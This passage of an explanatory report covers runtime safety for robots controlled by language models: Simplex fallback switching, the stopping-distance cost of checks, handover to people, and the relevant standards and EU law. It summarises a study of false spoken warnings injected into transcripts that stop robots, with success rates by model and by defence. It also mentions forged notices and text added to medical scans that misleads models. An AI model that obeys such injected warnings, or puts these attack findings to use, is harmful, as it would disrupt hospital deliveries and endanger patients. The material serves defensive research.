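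1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m, or about 1.1 m

If a trolley is one metre ahead, the state is safe for the moment because the robot has not hit anything yet, but not recoverable because braking can no longer prevent a collision.

Let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance the robot needs to stop. Mehmood and colleagues' rules then become:

switch to the simple controller if h < λ

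return control to the advanced controller if h > mλ, where m is greater than 1

Here, λ is the most that h can fall in one control cycle, whatever the advanced controller does. The worst command is to speed up towards the trolley, which shortens the gap and lengthens the stopping distance. If a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the robot can accelerate at 1 metre per second per second, h can fall by almost 0.3 metres. At full speed, the simple controller therefore takes over when the trolley is about 1.4 metres away.

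With m set to 10, the planner regains control only when h exceeds 3 metres. If the robot has stopped, the trolley must be more than 3 metres away. This stricter rule prevents the robot from switching between controllers several times a second, but a busy corridor may rarely have 3 metres free. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead uses a minimum time under the simple controller, so that the machine is stable before it switches back.

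These rules depend on how well the designer knows which states are recoverable, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also notes. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop, so a switch that acts at 1.4 metres is too late.

The switch and the simple controller also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee holds only if both run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops them removes the protection. Sha adds that faults in the advanced controller must not be able to corrupt the simple one. The delivery robot's fallback should therefore not depend on the computer that runs its planner. In the drone design described in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers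 calculate commands continuously, so the switch can change to the safe one at any time.

Some fallbacks are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands.

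Like other checks for physical danger, Simplex would not stop the trip to Station 103, because the robot can brake safely at any point on the way. A designer could also trigger the switch when the authorisation gate rejects several actions in a row. That would keep the package out of the wrong ward, but anyone with a printed notice could then force the robot into its fallback.

### How much distance a check costs

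A robot keeps moving while a monitor checks whether it should brake. If v is its speed, t the time the check takes and b its braking rate, the distance it needs is:

distance = vt + v² / 2b

For the loaded delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second, the results are:

| Check | Time | Distance travelled during the check | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 0 m | 1.1 m |
| Fast check | 0.2 s | 0.3 m | 1.4 m |
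| Check by a large model | 2 s | 3.0 m | 4.1 m |

If someone steps out of a doorway 2 metres ahead, the robot stops in time with the fast check. With the slow, 2-second check, it hits them at full speed before it begins to brake. To stop within 2 metres, it could travel no faster than about 0.8 metres per second with the slow check, compared with 1.8 with the fast one.

To decide whether to brake, the machine must therefore use fast checks, such as distance limits, reachable sets and control barrier functions. Randomised smoothing of camera images would be too slow.

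A slow judge is still useful before the robot sets off, because the robot isn't moving during a two-second check. Liu and colleagues recommend using fast geometric checks to enforce hard limits in the control loop and a large model to review the robot's behaviour less often, with extra reviews when something looks unusual.

A model's longest delay matters more than its average delay. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that language models cannot always meet real-time deadlines, and that putting one directly in the control loop risks sudden delays and unstable movement. A timer, as in Sha's sorting example, solves part of this problem by switching to the simple controller when the model misses its deadline. But an attacker who can slow the model down can then trigger the fallback at will, so the fallback should disrupt the machine's work as little as possible.

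### False warnings that stop robots

Attackers may be able to stop a robot with a false safety warning, without slowing anything down. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, April 2026) studies how easily such warnings can do this. A hidden loudspeaker could deliver the warning, and a model that heeds safety warnings may obey it without breaking any of its rules.

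The researchers tested Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B by having each make decisions for a simulated household robot. Each model received a picture of a room, the robot's current task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech, to which the researchers had added short false warnings. It then chose one of 25 functions, such as picking something up, alerting a person or stopping.

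They tried seven system prompts, one without a defence and six with different defences. They also routed the audio in three ways. In the first, everyone's speech, including the operator's, went into one unlabelled transcript. In the second, labels marked the operator as verified and the source of the false warning as unknown. In the third, the operator typed, and only other people's speech went into the transcript.

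Three different false warnings stopped Gemini-3-Flash in 98.3% of trials, the highest success rate. A single warning stopped it in 74.2%, and the same warning sent three times stopped it in 80.0%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same danger. This would be sensible if the warnings came from different people or sensors, but one attacker sent them all.

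Those trials used the most effective warnings. Across all 15 warnings and all seven prompts, a single warning stopped the models in 5–14% of trials with the two audio arrangements and in 2–4% when the operator typed. A separate channel for the operator therefore helps but does not solve the problem.

Besides hard stops, Steinberg and Gal report a disruption rate, which counts every response that fails to advance the task, including false alerts to people and replies that only acknowledge the warning. The table shows their results for the five most effective warnings, averaged over the four models.

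| Defence in the system prompt | Hard stops | All disruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 72% |
| Obey only registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 31% | 50% |
| Slow down and alert the operator instead of stopping | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through a checklist | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore all audio | 12% | 41% |
| Require three warnings within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

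Qwen's results show why the second measure matters. When its prompt said to ignore audio, Qwen stopped in only 10% of trials, but the disruption rate was 98%. It usually replied that it had noted the warning and would continue, but used up its turn without continuing. The attack accounted for only about a third of this disruption, because Qwen often failed to continue under this prompt even without a false warning.

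The defences that reduced false stops also reduced responses to real hazards. When prompted to ignore audio, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. GPT-5-Nano stopped for only 1.7% of false warnings, but it also responded to only 0.6% of real ones. A real warning and a false one can contain the same words, as with the forged notice.

Safety training does not seem to be the cause. Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen with most of this training removed, and false warnings stopped it about as often as the original (14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8%).

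A robot that often stops unnecessarily can still be well designed. If nobody abuses it, a robot that stops whenever someone shouts a warning is probably safer than one that doesn't, and the models hardly ever stopped when there was no warning. Stopping at every warning is harder to justify when stopping is dangerous, or when someone can stop a whole fleet. Steinberg and Gal point out that one compromised speech-recognition service could send false warnings to many robots at once.

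### Responding to a warning nobody has verified

All six defences left the decision to the model. Steinberg and Gal recommend making it outside the model, though they did not test this. The simplest way is an emergency stop button wired to the motors and brakes, so that it works whatever the model does. The planner can then give less weight to spoken warnings, because people have another way to stop the robot. Someone who has fallen in front of the robot may not be able to reach the button, though, so it still needs sensors that detect people and trigger a brake.

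A hospital's fire system could sign its alarms so that ordinary software can verify their source before passing them to the robot's planner. Telling the model to obey only registered voices worked poorly because it received only a transcript, from which it could not identify the speaker. The speech-recognition software would have to check the voice. Even then, the robot should not ignore all unverified warnings, because a visitor with no registered voice might shout that it is about to hit a child.

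The models in the tests had a picture of the room but no readings from the robot's own parts, so they could not check a claim about something the camera did not show. Independent sensors, such as temperature sensors, smoke detectors and a laser scanner, could settle many such claims. Several shouted warnings should count as one piece of evidence unless the system knows that they come from different people.

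The robot can slow down while it checks. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts its stopping distance from 1.1 metres to about 13 centimetres. If it slows down for 20 seconds, it arrives about 13 seconds late. An attacker who constantly repeated the warning could triple the journey time, but the medicine would still arrive. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar progression as uncertainty grows, first tightening limits, then blocking individual actions, and finally switching to the simple controller.

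Ordinary software has to slow the machine. When Steinberg and Gal put a similar rule in the system prompt instead, Qwen's disruption rate was 100%.

### Restarting after a stop

A robot that restarts by itself recovers quickly from false alarms, but it may also drive into someone who is still on the floor. A robot that always waits for a person avoids that, but is easy to keep out of service. The right rule depends on why the robot stopped. A hospital might use rules like these:

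| Reason | Response | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified spoken warning | Slow down and check the sensors | No sign of danger for 20 seconds |
| Obstacle too close | Brake | A clear path, with the extra margin for returning control |
| Several unauthorised actions in a row | Pull over and stop | An operator who has seen the log |
| Signed fire alarm | Clear the doorway, then stop | A signed all-clear |
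| Emergency button | Brake and cut power to the motors | A person standing beside the robot |

Automatic restarts also need a limit, such as three in an hour. Repeated stops at the same place suggest that something there is causing them, and a person who goes to look may find the forged notice. An attacker could use up the three restarts, but doing so would alert staff.

A restarted planner may produce the same mistaken plan again if the notice is still in its context window or stored memory. The software should therefore restart the planner from the signed order, without any text the planner has read since, and keep a separate copy of that text for investigators.

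Designers need to test the fallback itself. Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover as a safety property because many physical actions are irreversible. They suggest measuring how often the fallback succeeds after testers deliberately cause a fault, and how long it takes. For the delivery robot, testers might crash the planner in a crowded corridor, on a ramp and halfway into a lift.

### Handing over to a person

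Handing control to an operator works badly in an emergency because the operator needs time to understand what is happening. If that takes ten seconds, the delivery robot travels 15 metres at 1.5 metres per second, and a car travels 300 metres at 30 metres per second. The machine should therefore reach a safe state first and then call for help. If it cannot stop safely, it must keep operating safely until someone responds. A ventilator, for example, must keep the patient breathing for the minute or more that a nurse may need to reach it.

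People can also be overloaded. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm. Waymo (2025) reported that its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

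Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally makes 10 requests for help a minute, and each takes a person 30 seconds. Five people could just keep up, so a team of 20 is four times the staff needed. If a power cut raises the rate to 100 requests a minute, the 20 people can answer only 40 of them. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. An attacker who could make many machines ask for help at once would have the same effect.

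Stopped machines can make the queue harder to clear. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult when remote helpers deal with each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could block emergency services in an earthquake or fire.

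Operators can also be out of practice, because the better the machine works, the less often they have to take over. The cases that do reach them tend to be the hardest. Someone who drives a delivery robot by remote control once a year will probably be slow and clumsy at it. Hospitals could schedule regular manual deliveries and rehearse failures, including ones in which the robot's explanation is wrong.

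Like the approval screen, the handover screen should not rely on the planner's output. It can show the signed order, along with the robot's position, current movement and reason for stopping, all three supplied by the monitor and the sensors. If nobody answers, the robot should stay in its safe state and call someone else rather than return control to the planner.

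## What do safety standards, laws and official guidance require?

A hospital that buys a delivery robot has to deal with laws, technical standards and official advice. Laws are binding, standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and the advice is optional. The advice is currently the most specific about language models, and some of the most relevant law does not apply yet.

### Advice for industrial plant

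In December 2025, nine agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment works. The advice appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

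The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their main reason is that models are unreliable and can give an operator a plausible but false reading. They list prompt injection as a separate risk.

According to CISA, language models typically belong in a plant's business network, where they can work on data exported from the equipment. Smaller predictive models may run closer to the machinery, for example to detect early signs of a fault. The plant should send data out to the AI system without giving that system persistent access back in. A model misled by a false maintenance record would then be unable to operate a valve directly, although an engineer might still act on its bad recommendation.

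The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. If AI changes the control logic, safety thresholds or readings from other sensors should trigger human intervention. Every process that uses AI needs a way to return to traditional automation or manual operation, and operators should set thresholds for switching.

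The advice leaves the choice of thresholds to each operator. Suppose a water company lets a model adjust the chlorine dose, but returns to its old controller if the two doses differ by more than 10%. An attacker could still keep the dose 9% too low for weeks. The threshold protects people only if every dose it allows is safe indefinitely.

### Advice on AI agents

Six of the nine agencies published advice on agents in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) deals mainly with office and business systems and refers readers to the December advice for governance of AI in operational technology. It recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which probably excludes carrying medicine between wards.

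Some of its recommendations resemble the signed order that Chepuri and Srivastava propose for the hospital robot. The agencies recommend that authorised commands carry a cryptographic signature and that software check permissions at every request instead of only at startup. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, which is weaker protection if the same text can mislead both agents.

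The agencies also advise that an agent should, by default, stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which suits an office assistant better than a drone in flight. They also recommend that agents keep some functions working when others fail, which is more suitable for a drone or ventilator.

The restriction to low-risk tasks may be a starting point, since in July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy. But according to the May advice, gaps in current tests can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A hospital would therefore struggle to show that its robot was ready for more autonomy.

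### What functional-safety standards assume

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, covers electronic and programmable systems that people depend on for protection. An engineer first identifies the hazards, then specifies a safety function for each one, such as "brake if an obstacle is within one metre". The standard sets four safety integrity levels. A function that is needed only occasionally may fail 1–10% of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and 0.001–0.01% at the highest.

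The calculation covers random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. Design mistakes don't occur at random, so the standard relies on careful specification, review and testing to prevent them. A language model fits poorly into this process because engineers can't review billions of weights line by line against a specification. The 2010 edition's tables of software techniques recommend against using AI to correct faults at every level above the lowest.

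An engineer can't reliably compare attack success rates with these levels, because the rates aren't fixed properties of the machine. RoboGuard's 2.3%, for example, looks good enough for the lowest level, but that figure rose when the attacker knew more about the system.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats if a malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, but it leaves the details to security standards. It has no method for showing that a learned model will resist a misleading sign.

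ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies uses of AI by their role in safety and by how far engineers can apply existing safety standards to the technology. It discusses malicious inputs and describes using a separate supervisory function to keep an AI system within safe limits. However, it sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a robot against it.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. These help against someone who breaks into a robot's controller. They are harder to apply to a forged notice that a robot reads, because the person who puts it up never connects to the robot or changes its software. The standard also does not cover service robots, such as those that make hospital deliveries.

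### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets binding requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist unauthorised outsiders who try to exploit vulnerabilities to change the systems' use, output or performance.

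These two duties match a distinction in machine-learning research. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. For example, glare on a camera lens is a non-adversarial cause, while a sticker designed to mislead the model is an adversarial one.

Article 15 calls for measures, "where appropriate", against adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It doesn't mention prompt injection, but this description is probably broad enough to cover a forged notice.

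The article sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't specify how strong an attacker the developer must test against. It provides only for the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. A developer could therefore report a near-zero success rate on a fixed set of attacks, although Nasr and colleagues showed that this is very weak evidence of robustness. Much will depend on the technical standards that accompany the law. If a developer follows an officially recognised standard, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

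These standards are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements partly for this reason. It also changed how they reach machinery. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on malicious interference |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for high-risk uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as safety components in water and electricity supply |
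| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

Article 15 will not apply directly to AI in machinery. According to a document on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website, the 2026 amendment moved these requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write that regulation's version of them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect will depend on the exact content of the Commission's rules.

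The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard, and the machine must record any intervention in its software. Where appropriate, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation.

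The rules on corruption would cover someone who alters the delivery robot's software or sends it false commands from a laptop, but they don't clearly cover a notice on the wall, which leaves the software intact. The rule on malicious attempts is broader, and published attacks make it hard for a manufacturer to argue that misleading signs are unforeseeable. But that rule applies only if the attack leads to a hazardous situation, such as a notice sending the robot down a staircase. It might not apply to the trip to Station 103, because the regulation mainly concerns people in or near the machine, and the patient waiting for the medicine is in another ward.

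Another rule might cover that trip. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". Going to Station 103 would break this rule if the task is this particular delivery, but not if the task is delivering packages around the hospital. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model whose weights no longer change after training.

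The consultancy IBF Solutions says a European standard, EN 50742, may help manufacturers meet the rules on corruption and control systems. It says the standard is meant to stop outside interference from compromising a machine's safety functions.

In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for the cybersecurity requirements to be delayed until December 2027, citing a shortage of experts and the cost of complying twice with overlapping rules. The July amendment did not include this delay, and a later document from the Northern Ireland Assembly still gives 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation starts to apply.

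### Is the planner a safety component?

The new requirements for AI in machinery will apply only to high-risk systems, so a manufacturer has to work out whether the robot's planner is high-risk. That depends largely on whether the planner is a safety component. Under the European Union's amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. An AI system that only automates work or adds convenience has no safety function.

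The planner's purpose is to deliver packages, so it doesn't meet the first test. Whether it meets the second depends on the rest of the robot. If the planner can drive the robot into a patient, its failure clearly endangers people. If separate brakes and speed limits prevent such collisions regardless of what the planner does, the manufacturer could argue that the planner is not a safety component. A regulator might reply that the planner could still endanger a patient by delivering medicine to the wrong ward.

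This gives manufacturers a good reason to build independent safety controls. It could also mean that nobody has to test the planner against forged notices, because the law treats the planner as an ordinary convenience feature.

### Medical devices

Software that reads medical scans faces stricter rules than the delivery robot. Clusmann and colleagues showed that text added to an image or request could make models miss cancers. A diagnostic product with this weakness would usually count as high-risk AI in the EU. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists medical devices among the products for which the high-risk rules start in August 2028. Medical devices will then have to meet Article 15 directly, unlike machinery.

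A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a model before the start date can keep selling identical units without meeting these requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage manufacturers from redesigning old products to resist new attacks.

US law requires manufacturers of internet-capable medical devices to have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates these devices, published draft guidance on AI in January 2025. Its examples of threats include poisoned training data and model evasion, in which someone crafts or alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. The altered scans fit this description well. Unlike the legal requirement, the draft guidance is only advice on how manufacturers might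 address these threats.

### Can a language model have any part in safety?

One view is that language models should have no role in safety functions, as the December 2025 advice recommends. Engineers cannot verify them, they sometimes generate false information, and outsiders can manipulate them. A plant that has run safely for decades with simple controllers gains little from using a model to control an emergency shutdown.

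Zheng and colleagues take the other view, that a model may control a machine as long as a verified safety layer can overrule it. The machine's physical safety then doesn't depend on the model being right.

Both views assign the safety function to something simpler than a language model. In practice, they disagree about ordinary control. The agencies want to limit AI control without a person involved, even when the AI isn't making safety decisions. A person could approve a delivery robot's destination, but not each of its movements.

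Some dangers, such as bleach in a drinking glass, are harder to handle because a simple layer cannot recognise them. Language models can help with these, and that help would be lost if they were banned from any role in safety. A reasonable compromise is to let a model add restrictions but never remove one that the verified layer has imposed.
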